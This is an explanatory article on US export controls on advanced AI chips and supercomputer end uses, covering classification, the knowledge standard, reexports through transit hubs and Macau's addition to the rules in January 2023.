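# Export controls on supercomputer end uses and the diversion of chips through Macau and other transit hubs

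## How US export rules follow a chip abroad

The United States controls the export of advanced computer chips to China, and some of its controls depend on how the buyer will use the chips. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence for many chips and computers if they know the goods will go into a supercomputer in China. The same rule has applied since January 2023 to Macau, the Chinese special administrative region across the Pearl River estuary from Hong Kong. The requirements apply to the goods wherever they are, so they bind traders in third countries as well as American companies. US prosecutors allege that controlled chips have still reached China through intermediaries in other countries.

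The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules.

Governments have treated the largest computers as strategic goods for decades. Weapons laboratories use them to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and intelligence agencies use them to break codes. More recently the training of large AI models has come to need machines of the same class. In the rule that first imposed the China controls, BIS (2022) cited Chinese work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. It also recalled that in 2015 it had restricted sales to four organisations over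 supercomputers in China that it believed served nuclear explosive work. (In the EAR "supercomputer" has a technical meaning, a set computing capacity within a set volume.)

### Jurisdiction over a chip from Taiwan

An item can need a licence only if it is "subject to the EAR", BIS's term for what falls under its jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations on scope, covers everything in the United States, including goods in transit, and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content, generally more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, as when someone in Lagos carries an American pencil to the house next door.

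Nvidia, whose chips figure in the cases, designs its processors in California, but the contract manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them in Taiwan. A chip that goes from there to a server factory elsewhere in Asia may never enter the United States. BIS can still control it through the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under the EAR because of the US technology behind them. A chip from a foreign factory qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as chip-design programs. It also qualifies if the factory, or any equipment essential to production there, including testing equipment, is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. The condition is easy to meet because every maker of leading-edge chips depends on some American tools.

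The rule now has many versions, each combining a condition on how the item was made with a condition on where it is going, who will receive it or what it will be used for. For advanced AI chips, the destination condition covers any location worldwide. Another version covers a much wider range of goods, but only when the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau.

### Classifying the chip

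Whether an item needs a licence depends first on what it is. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, explains how to read one. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The remaining digits identify the entry. So 3A090 is an entry for electronic components, specifically advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Goods subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as pencils, are labelled EAR99.

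The text of 3A090, in the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, sorts processors mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks run largely by repeating this step. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

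The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a, the most restricted class of processor. A chip would reach the threshold with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or with 600 trillion at 8 bits. Chips commonly run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length keeps a manufacturer from lowering the score by advertising a different format. If formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The score excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in "sparse" data.

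If BIS used only a TPP threshold for the whole chip, buyers could get around it by buying more, smaller chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which puts it in the same category as the H100.

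Applying these rules requires knowing what the finished chip can do, but a contract manufacturer may have only its customer's word for it. When such a manufacturer ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer, or by a few other narrow means, but not with an assurance from the end user.

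### Destination, end user and end use

Once the item has its classification number, a seller has to ask where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. Any one of the answers can mean that the seller needs a licence.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, while Macau is a separate destination that BIS names alongside the group. Each entry on the control list states which groups need a licence, but the printed entry has not always been reliable. In August 2026 the entry for 3A090.a still required a licence for every country, a requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left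 companies unsure which older ones still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for five further countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

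A licence requirement can also depend on the end user. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified items without a licence. In 2022 BIS widened the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese organisations already on the list could not receive without a licence. Because the list works by name, it does not cover new companies until they are added. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. A broader end-user control on advanced chips applies whether or not a company is listed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence to export these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country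 or Macau, even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

The supercomputer rule is an end-use control, which means it depends on what the item will be used for. A seller may be free to ship an ordinary processor to an office in Beijing but need a licence for the same processor if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer across the street. The goods and the address on the crate don't show which case applies, so the rule's reach depends heavily on what counts as knowing.

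The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. Besides positive knowledge of a circumstance, the term includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and BIS allows that awareness to be inferred from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in US anti-bribery law since 1988, where it is used against companies that pay bribes through agents. A commentary from NYU reduces it to the question "What did you really think was happening?" BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that should prompt a seller to look further. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, one of those it added in 2023 is a mismatch between the customer's stated use and the item's normal use.

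The definition still leaves honest ignorance as a defence to an end-use control. A distributor with a plausible customer, address and purpose on file may have no reason to suspect anything, and proving otherwise requires showing what information it had when it shipped.

### One server, three transactions

Suppose a company in California sells a server with eight H100s to a distributor in Malaysia in December 2026. The sale is an export because the server leaves the United States. The California company must hold the licence, unless the server is going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The freight forwarder that handles the crate on the way is an "intermediate consignee", which acts only as an agent for delivery. If the distributor were in Texas instead, the first sale would be domestic, and the distributor would become the exporter when it shipped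 the server abroad.

The distributor then sells the server to a data-centre operator in another part of Malaysia. Although the server crosses no border, the sale is an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The distributor needs authorisation for the sale unless the original licence already covered the operator. An owner who kept the server but put it to a different use that required a licence would also need authorisation.

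Some months later the operator sells the server to a company in Shenzhen and ships it there. Shipping an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and the operator needs a US licence for this one, even though neither party is American and the shipment doesn't pass through the United States. If the operator ships the server without a licence, anyone who later finances, services or resells it knowing of the breach also commits a violation, under General Prohibition Ten.

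If the operator does apply, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, which means that BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to give reasons for approval. Under a case-by-case policy, BIS and the other reviewing agencies weigh each application without that presumption. If BIS decides to refuse, it sends a letter with its reasons, and the applicant has 45 days to persuade BIS to change its decision.

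A license to sell H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen may be easier to get if the chips ship directly from the United States than if they ship from a third country. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved direct exports from the United States to China and Macau to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips such as the H100. Exporters must meet conditions that include testing by an independent US laboratory before shipment and a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume sold to US customers. Reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips remained under a presumption of denial. BIS has a chance to inspect and count chips exported directly from the United States, but not chips sold from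 a warehouse in Malaysia.

If Shenzhen was the destination all along, the company in California makes an unlicensed export to China the moment the crate leaves, even though the crate goes to Malaysia first. Under the definitions in BIS's scope chapter, an item that merely transits one country on its way to another is an export to the final destination. The physical journey is the same in both versions and only the plan behind the first sale differs, so investigators look for messages, invoices and side agreements as well as shipping records.

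A company in Shenzhen can also rent a server in Malaysia over the internet. The server never leaves Malaysia, so there is no reexport. BIS did not introduce a rule on such remote access until November 2026 (BIS, 2026).

The operator in Malaysia is therefore legally required to apply to the US government for a licence, but establishing the facts is harder. US law authorises BIS to investigate abroad, check buyers before it grants a licence and verify shipments afterwards. However, BIS undertakes to follow the host country's laws as far as possible, so its officers cannot simply enter the warehouse.

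## The 2022 rule on supercomputers in China

Before October 2022 the United States restricted Chinese supercomputing mainly by targeting specific organisations. In February 2015 BIS added four of them to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS linked to nuclear explosive work. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, headed the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers at the time.

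BIS added five more organisations in June 2019, citing their military ties and their part in developing exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. They were Sugon (a leading Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers), three companies in the Haiguang (Hygon) chip group, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. It added seven more in April 2021: the processor designer Phytium, two other chip designers, and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. BIS said these seven bought American goods for activities that supported China's military, its modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

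A list of named organisations is always out of date. The number of national supercomputing centres on it rose from three to seven between 2015 and 2021, and until BIS named a centre, a seller could generally ship ordinary American processors there without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, needs a majority vote and "specific and articulable facts" about an organisation to add it. BIS also has to track each organisation's aliases and addresses. By October 2022 it listed three aliases and eight addresses for NUDT, and nine aliases for Sugon.

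Adding an organisation to the Entity List did little to restrict its supply of goods made abroad, because a listing applies only to items subject to the EAR. A processor that a Taiwanese factory made to Phytium's design often fell outside those rules. BIS acknowledged in 2022 that foreign factories make many of the supercomputer parts that rely on American technology, and that conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution.

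BIS already had controls that did not depend on naming buyers, in separate sections of the EAR that forbid unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work. But these controls depend on the seller knowing what the buyer will use the machine for, and the same machine can model the weather or a warhead. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes the purpose even harder to establish. BIS cited this as a reason its existing knowledge-based controls had become somewhat less effective. The 2022 rule instead covered supercomputers according to their size, regardless of how they are used.

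### Ordinary processors and the machines they go into

The supercomputer control is paragraph (a)(1) of § 744.23 of the EAR. It took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after the parts of the same section on chip factories. The February 2025 version, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers items in eight entries of the Commerce Control List. It covers integrated circuits in six of them and computers, electronic assemblies and components in six, with four entries in both groups.

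| Entry | What it covers, broadly | Licence for China without the supercomputer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | Electronics under international controls | Usually |
| 3A991 | Less advanced electronics, including many general-purpose processors | Generally no |
| 4A003 | High-performance computers | Above a set speed |
| 4A004 | Computers of unusual design, such as optical ones | Usually |
| 4A994 | Other computers and their parts | Generally no |
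| 5A002 | Equipment with strong encryption | Yes, though exceptions often apply |
| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating encryption | Yes, though exceptions often apply |
| 5A992 | Mass-market products with encryption | Generally no |

Much of the rule's reach comes from the entries marked "generally no". According to BIS's glossary, 3A991, 4A994 and most of 5A992 are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and in 2022 the relevant anti-terrorism requirement applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. A company could therefore sell a mid-range server processor to a Chinese university without a licence, unless the university was on the Entity List or another end-use or end-user control applied. Under the rule, the company needed a licence if it knew the university would install the processor in a supercomputer.

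Some exporters thought the rule was too broad. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule and answered public comments on it, records an objection that even a standard laptop could need a licence if someone "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that the definition of a supercomputer had clear technical parameters, but it did not exempt laptops used this way.

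The supercomputer list does not include 3A090 and 4A090, the codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. These items have their own licence requirement for China, regardless of end use. But some products with the performance of an AI chip fall under other codes, for example because they contain encryption. In 2023 BIS gave nine entries a separate ".z" paragraph for such products. Six of the nine are on the supercomputer list, so both the supercomputer rule and the AI chip controls can apply to the same chip.

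### From development to repair

The rule covers the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing of a supercomputer. The 2022 text also listed "use", but the EAR define that word as the last six of these activities, so its removal changed little. Another clause covers parts that reach the supercomputer inside another product. BIS's example is a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer. The chip's seller needs a licence if it knows the server will go into a supercomputer, even though it sells the chip to a server factory.

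Because the rule covered repair, it also applied to machines that China already had. Exporters of spare parts can often use a licence exception, a standing permission for a defined kind of shipment, to replace a broken component one for one, but no exception is available for supercomputer items. A commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions at least for equipment that companies had shipped lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused because parts were important to keeping such equipment running, and the agency no longer supported that use in China. A supercomputing centre could keep the American hardware it had bought legally, but a supplier who knew about the machine could not replace a failed processor without a licence.

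It is less clear what counts as "used in" a supercomputer. BIS considered the example of a supercomputer manufacturer's office network. It agreed that equipment which plays no part in the listed activities falls outside the rule, but added that the exporter would still have to analyse how the network related to the prohibited work. BIS contradicted itself on data storage. A commenter asked it to confirm that a free-standing storage unit was not a "component" under the rule. BIS disagreed, then wrote that such a unit is not a component of a computer, and in the next sentence that it does count as a component under the clause on parts inside other parts. A cautious storage company would therefore apply for a licence.

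BIS confirmed that merely selling a supercomputer is not one of the listed activities, though the general ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation still applies.

### Where the machine stands and what the seller knows

The 2022 rule applied to supercomputers "located in or destined to" China. "Destined to" covers machines still being built elsewhere. If a factory in Thailand assembles a system for delivery to Chengdu, its suppliers are already dealing with a supercomputer destined to China. The rule covered Hong Kong from the start, but not Macau. Three weeks after issuing the rule, BIS nevertheless encouraged exporters in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) to watch for red flags when shipping to Macau. BIS added Macau to the rule in January 2023 and the rest of Country Group D:5 later that year.

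Paragraph (a)(1) applies to supercomputers in or destined to China, regardless of who owns them. It therefore does not cover a supercomputer in Johor that belongs to a Shanghai company. In November 2023, BIS introduced a separate test based on where a buyer is headquartered, but that test is in another paragraph and concerns advanced chips.

The rule applies only if the seller has knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the shipment. BIS can also supply that knowledge by telling a company that shipments to a particular user need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in a supercomputer. Such a notice can cover any item subject to the EAR, including goods outside the eight entries. Only one senior official, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give it, and a written notice must follow an oral one within two working days. A company that has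 received no notice must still make its own judgement.

### Applying for a licence

Under the 2022 rule, BIS reviewed applications for supercomputer items with a presumption of denial. A softer policy for some American and allied companies with chip factories in China did not cover supercomputers. Later amendments relaxed this for foreign investors. By February 2025, an end user headquartered in the United States or certain allied and partner countries had a presumption of approval unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owned a majority of it. BIS also considers an application case by case if a foreign product outside the control performs the same function. Other Chinese users still face a presumption of denial.

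BIS estimated in 2022 that § 744.23, including its provisions on chip factories, would bring in five more license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A company that knows its goods are for a Chinese supercomputer and expects a refusal has little reason to apply, so the rule works as a ban for most Chinese buyers.

In January 2026, BIS opened the way for case-by-case review of direct sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. It amended the review policy in § 744.23 for advanced chips but left the supercomputer paragraph unchanged. The H200 has the same single-precision speed as the H100, so about 3,000 of them in one hall count as a supercomputer. As the section is worded, BIS could license H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but apply a presumption of denial to ordinary processors that another supplier ships separately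 for the same hall. An exporter of H200s also has to certify that no end-use control prohibits the sale. It is unclear how BIS reconciles the H200 policy with the supercomputer ban in practice.

The supercomputer control remained in force in September 2026, when BIS's introduction to its end-use and end-user controls still listed it. If more than one of those controls applies to a buyer, the seller has to meet all of them.

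### The foreign direct product rule for supercomputers

The end-use control does not apply to processors that are not subject to the EAR, so BIS paired it with a dedicated foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(i).

The item must have the usual connection to American technology, software or equipment. For this rule, the technology or software can fall under any of 18 listed entries, which include fairly ordinary technology for electronics, computers and telecommunications.

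Someone must also know that the item will be used to develop, build, run or repair a supercomputer in a covered destination, or will go into the supercomputer or a component or piece of equipment for it.

Suppose a Chinese company designs a modest processor and a factory in Taiwan makes it with American equipment. This rule does not apply if the company sells the processor for office computers in Shenzhen, but if the factory knows that a batch is for a supercomputer there, that batch is subject to the EAR. The factory then has to check whether § 744.23 requires a licence, which it does for a processor under 3A991.

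Unlike the version for advanced AI chips, this rule sets no minimum performance. Industry asked BIS to limit its China-related rules of this kind to items that already needed a licence for China, warning that foreign manufacturers would otherwise redesign their products to avoid American technology. BIS declined, saying that the usefulness of many lower-level items does not depend on how advanced they are.

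Foreign manufacturers complained about how much they had to find out to apply the 2022 rules. A component maker has to determine whether a listed organisation is involved, whether its own product is or contains an advanced chip, and whether that product will end up in a supercomputer, perhaps several sales later. One commenter predicted that many companies would break the rules out of "simple ignorance or misunderstanding". BIS agreed that the burden had grown, but replied that each rule is a series of questions and that a company can stop at the first answer showing the rule doesn't apply.

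Different companies in the supply chain hold the information needed to apply the rule. The manufacturer knows what equipment it used but may not know the final customer, while a distributor near the end of the chain may know the customer but nothing about the factory. To help, BIS created a model certificate in which a supplier attests that its goods would be subject to the EAR if they went to a covered destination. BIS introduced it in 2022 for the advanced-chip rule and extended it in 2023 to all the foreign direct product rules. The certificate is voluntary, and a company that holds one must still investigate warning signs.

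### Stricter terms for 28 organisations

For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS dropped the supercomputer condition. Their entries carry a "footnote 4", which points to another foreign direct product rule. That rule covers almost any foreign-made goods with the required connection to American technology. The seller needs a licence if it knows that one of the 28 is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser, consignee or end user. It also needs one if the item will go into, or help to make, anything that one of the 28 produces, buys or orders.

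The 28 include all 16 organisations from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 listings described above. The other 12 are three universities, three chip organisations (one of them an institute of the state aerospace company CASC) and six companies known for surveillance or AI: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Dahua, iFlytek and Intellifusion. BIS described all 28 as listed between 2015 and 2021, but according to their entries, Northwestern Polytechnical University was first listed in 2001 and the CASC institute only in August 2022.

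After April 2021, American companies needed a licence to sell Phytium anything subject to the EAR, but foreign factories could often still make its processors without one. Since October 2022, those factories have also needed a licence if their production relies on American tools or technology, whatever the processors are for. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. It applies a more lenient policy to five of the surveillance and AI companies for a short list of items and for goods needed to fight infectious disease.

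The rule can apply even when the goods are not going to a listed organisation. A commenter asked about a third party that buys components from one of the 28 and adds a foreign-made part for a customer with no connection to the listed organisation. BIS answered that the added part needs a licence because fitting it is a step in the larger process of producing the listed organisation's item. On that reading, a server maker that mounts foreign memory on a Phytium circuit board needs a licence for any memory that is subject to the rule. BIS was less definite about cases where a listed organisation only holds shares in one of the companies involved. It said the answer would depend on the facts and that companies could write in for advice.

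### The definition and its arithmetic

For everyone else, the rule depends on whether the machine is a supercomputer, which the EAR defines as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 double-precision petaflops, or at least 200 single-precision petaflops, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second on numbers that may have a fractional part. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits and single precision in 32. The definition in BIS's glossary in August 2026 was the same as the October 2022 definition.

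The volume of 41,600 cubic feet comes from a count of equipment racks. A note to the definition gives an example of a rack 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, which occupies 104 cubic feet. The full volume equals 400 of these racks, which at 16 square feet each cover 6,400 square feet, somewhat more than a basketball court. The volume may include the gaps between racks, and adjacent floors if the system occupies more than one.

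Because the capacity is theoretical, nobody has to run the machine to measure it. The speed on the chip's datasheet, multiplied by the number of chips, is enough. An H100 in its most powerful version performs 67 trillion single-precision operations per second, or 67 teraflops, and a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops:

200,000 teraflops ÷ 67 teraflops per chip ≈ 2,985 chips

About 3,000 H100s are enough to make a supercomputer under the rule. They fill 374 servers of eight chips each, which would fit within the 400 racks that the volume limit allows even with only one server per rack, a wasteful arrangement. To reach the threshold, 400 racks must average 500 single-precision teraflops each, and one eight-chip server has 536, so the volume limit hardly matters for chips of this class. A hall with four such servers in each of its 400 racks would have more than four times the threshold performance.

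The double-precision threshold could be reached with fewer chips. Nvidia's specifications list two double-precision speeds for this chip: 34 teraflops for its general-purpose circuits and 67 for its tensor cores, which are specialised for multiplying matrices. Reaching 100 petaflops takes about 2,940 chips at the lower speed, close to the single-precision figure, but only about 1,500 at the higher one. The definition does not specify which circuits to count, but "maximum theoretical" favours the higher speed, so a cautious exporter would start asking questions at about 1,500 chips.

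The threshold was high for scientific computing in 2022. Tianhe-2, the machine behind the 2015 listings, had a theoretical peak of about 55 double-precision petaflops when it was the world's fastest supercomputer, so in that form it would not have counted as one under the 2022 rule. The threshold is not high for AI, because leading developers were already training models on many thousands of chips in 2022, and reaching it takes fewer chips with each faster generation.

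### Several buildings

A "system" in the EAR is any combination of items that operate together to perform a function. The second note to the supercomputer definition describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores working in parallel. When a commenter asked what "closely coupled" meant, BIS replied that the note was only descriptive and added no requirement. It used the term to mean cores in the same location with a high-speed connection between them, such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and not computers linked over the internet across long distances.

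Some cases are less clear, such as two halls on one campus that each hold 1,600 H100s and are linked by a fast optical cable. Each hall has about 107 single-precision petaflops, well short of the 200 threshold, but together they have 214. They are in the same location in the everyday sense and may work on a single task, which suggests one system. But a space containing both halls and the ground between them may well be larger than 41,600 cubic feet. Neither the definition nor BIS's answers settle whether the space must be continuous, or whether an exporter may add up the volumes of the two halls and leave out the gap.

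In its FAQs, BIS treats each chip factory building as a separate facility, even on a shared campus, although sellers must take care that their goods go to the right building. BIS gave no such rule for supercomputers. This uncertainty matters most for clusters only slightly above the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, by contrast, would have to be split into more than 30 pieces before each fell below 200 petaflops.

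A commercial data centre is harder to classify. An operator may have 3,000 chips in one hall and rent them to hundreds of customers, with no task ever running on more than a few dozen. The chips share a network and have the capacity of a supercomputer, but it is debatable whether they operate together to perform a function. The reference to capacity suggests that what the machine could do matters more than how the operator divides it on a given day, so a seller who assumed the opposite would be taking a risk.

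### Chips for low-precision work

The definition reflects the needs of scientific computing. Simulations of explosions or airflow repeat a calculation a huge number of times, and small rounding errors can accumulate, so the programs often use 64-bit, or double-precision, numbers. Export officials had measured computers by their 64-bit performance for years. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the administration concluded that double-precision arithmetic was the most meaningful measure of high-performance computing.

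Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so developers train them largely in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. The H100 is nearly 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in single precision (32-bit), but none of that extra speed counts towards the rule's definition of a supercomputer. The H100 is fast enough at 32 bits that this makes little difference, but it would matter for a chip that left out most of the 32-bit and 64-bit circuits.

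A hypothetical chip might perform 90 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 5 trillion at 32 bits, with very little capacity at 64 bits. Its TPP would be 90 × 16, or 1,440, which is too low for the controls on advanced AI chips. It would take 40,000 of these chips to reach the single-precision threshold for a supercomputer. An operator with slightly fewer would have the 16-bit capacity of about 3,600 H100s, but the system would not legally be a supercomputer. A faster chip of the same kind would leave less of a gap, because the chip itself would need a licence. The supercomputer definition and the chip thresholds measure different things, and BIS relies on the chip thresholds for most AI hardware.

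### Sellers who see part of an order

This calculation requires knowing the total number of chips. An operator who needs parts for 374 servers may split the purchase among ten distributors, so that each receives an order for 37 or 38 servers, about a tenth of the capacity that defines a supercomputer. Unless the buyer or someone else reveals the total, none of the distributors has knowledge as the EAR defines it or needs a licence under this rule for the ordinary processors it ships.

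One commenter called the Chinese supercomputer a "moving target", because an installation that is below the threshold when a seller checks it can later grow past it with parts from other suppliers. A signed end-use statement that is accurate when signed may be wrong a year later. To be certain, an exporter would have to obtain a new statement for every transaction with every computer installation in China, whatever its size. The commenter asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers instead.

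BIS replied that it would continue to add organisations connected with supercomputers to the Entity List, which means relying again on the list of names that the 2022 rule was meant to supplement. For buyers not on the list, it encouraged sellers to obtain end-use statements but did not expect them to get one from every computer user in China. Sellers should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, together with public sources, market data and what the goods can do, and look further if something seems wrong. A distributor who does that, finds nothing unusual and ships enough processors for 38 servers has probably complied with the rule, even if those processors complete a supercomputer.

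## Macau's addition to the rules in January 2023

The controls on AI chips and supercomputers took effect on 21 October 2022, and BIS extended them to Macau on 17 January 2023. For the 88 days in between, they covered China but not Macau. BIS confirmed this in its FAQs a week after the controls took effect, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff told clients in *Just the Facts* that Hong Kong counted as part of China but Macau still did not.

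### A separate destination since 1999

Portugal handed Macau to China on 20 December 1999. Seven months earlier, BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, gave the territory its own line on the chart that exporters use to look up licence requirements. *Addition of Macau to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999) put it in Country Groups D:1, D:3 and D:4, which cover national security, chemical and biological weapons, and missile technology. Exporters needed a licence for goods controlled on those grounds and on several others, including nuclear non-proliferation and crime control.

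It was never easy to export sensitive goods to Macau. But before October 2022, most AI chips were controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls did not apply to Macau. When BIS created a new licence requirement for the chips, it covered only China.

In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still listed Macau on its own line. Macau is not in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo group, so a control that BIS writes for that group does not cover Macau unless BIS names it. Many later provisions therefore use some version of the phrase "Macau or destinations specified in Country Group D:5".

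### A server sent to Macau in December 2022

Suppose a company in California sold a server with eight Nvidia A100s to a trading firm in Macau in December 2022. The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992 against the 3A090 threshold of 4,800. It also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, just enough to meet the entry's second condition at the time. Assume the server needed no licence under the older controls on fast computers, which did apply to Macau.

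The California company could ship the server without a licence unless it knew that the server would go on to the mainland, in which case the shipment would be an unlicensed export to China.

Two weeks later the Macau firm drives the server to Zhuhai, the mainland city next door. This is a reexport from Macau to China and needs a US licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The Macau firm breaks US law by moving the server without one. A California seller that asked sensible questions and received false answers has not broken the law.

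US officials could see only the first step. The California company had to file export information electronically, so the government had a record of the server and its declared buyer. But the sale needed no licence, so BIS received no application that would have let it vet the buyer or attach conditions. Any record of the crossing into Zhuhai was with the customs services of Macau and the mainland, which do not enforce US licence requirements.

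Officials would have seen even less if the server had been made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips then covered goods destined for China, so a foreign-made server on its way to Macau could fall outside the EAR until someone sent it on to Zhuhai. The Taiwanese seller would not have had to file anything in Washington.

Since 17 January 2023, the sale to Macau has itself required a licence, whether the server comes from California or Taiwan. BIS can therefore review the buyer before the server ships. If the seller ships without applying, investigators can bring a civil case over that shipment alone, without proving that the seller knew the server would go on to Zhuhai.

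### What the January rule changed

BIS made the change largely by inserting "or Macau" after "China" or "the PRC". The public could comment until 31 January, two weeks after the rule took effect. BIS wrote that the change drew on its review of the October controls and the questions it had received about them.

The rule added Macau to the licence requirements in seven entries of the Commerce Control List:

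| Entry | What the new requirement covers, broadly |
|---|---|
| 3A090 | Advanced AI chips |
| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies that contain them |
| 3B090 | Certain machines that deposit metals such as cobalt and tungsten during chip-making |
| 3D001 | Software for developing or producing 3A090 chips and 3B090 machines |
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing the same chips and machines |
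| 4D090 | Software for developing or producing 4A090 computers |
| 4E001 | Technology for 4A090 computers and 4D090 software |

Mass-market encryption products that match the performance of the AI chips also needed a licence for Macau, although their entries are not among the seven. BIS reviewed all these applications with a presumption of denial, except those for chip-making equipment going to American or allied companies in Macau. It also withdrew nearly all licence exceptions. A seller could still replace a broken AI chip one for one without a licence, but not one of the deposition machines.

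Part of the requirement covers exports from Macau. For example, a chip designer headquartered there needs a US licence to send a factory in Taiwan the design of an advanced AI chip made with American software, even if neither company is American.

BIS added Macau to the foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers. The advanced-chip rule now applied to foreign-made chips destined for Macau and to those that would go into computers destined there. BIS did not need to amend the rule for the 28 listed organisations, because that rule depends on the parties to a transaction and already applied if one of them bought through Macau.

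The limits on US persons, in § 744.6 of the EAR, work differently, because they cover items outside US jurisdiction. "US persons" here means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. An American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker is one example. Under the January rule the engineer needs a licence to service a Japanese machine at a factory in Macau if the engineer knows that the machine helps to make chips there and the factory makes any of the following:

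- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or a finer one
- NAND flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, with at least 128 layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less.

For certain equipment, materials, software and technology, the engineer needs a licence even if they do not know whether the factory is that advanced. BIS confirmed a week later that people who only arrange shipping or prepare financial documents do not need a licence, unless there is evidence that they know of a violation.

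BIS also added Macau to every part of § 744.23, which covers chip factories and makers of chip-making equipment as well as supercomputers.

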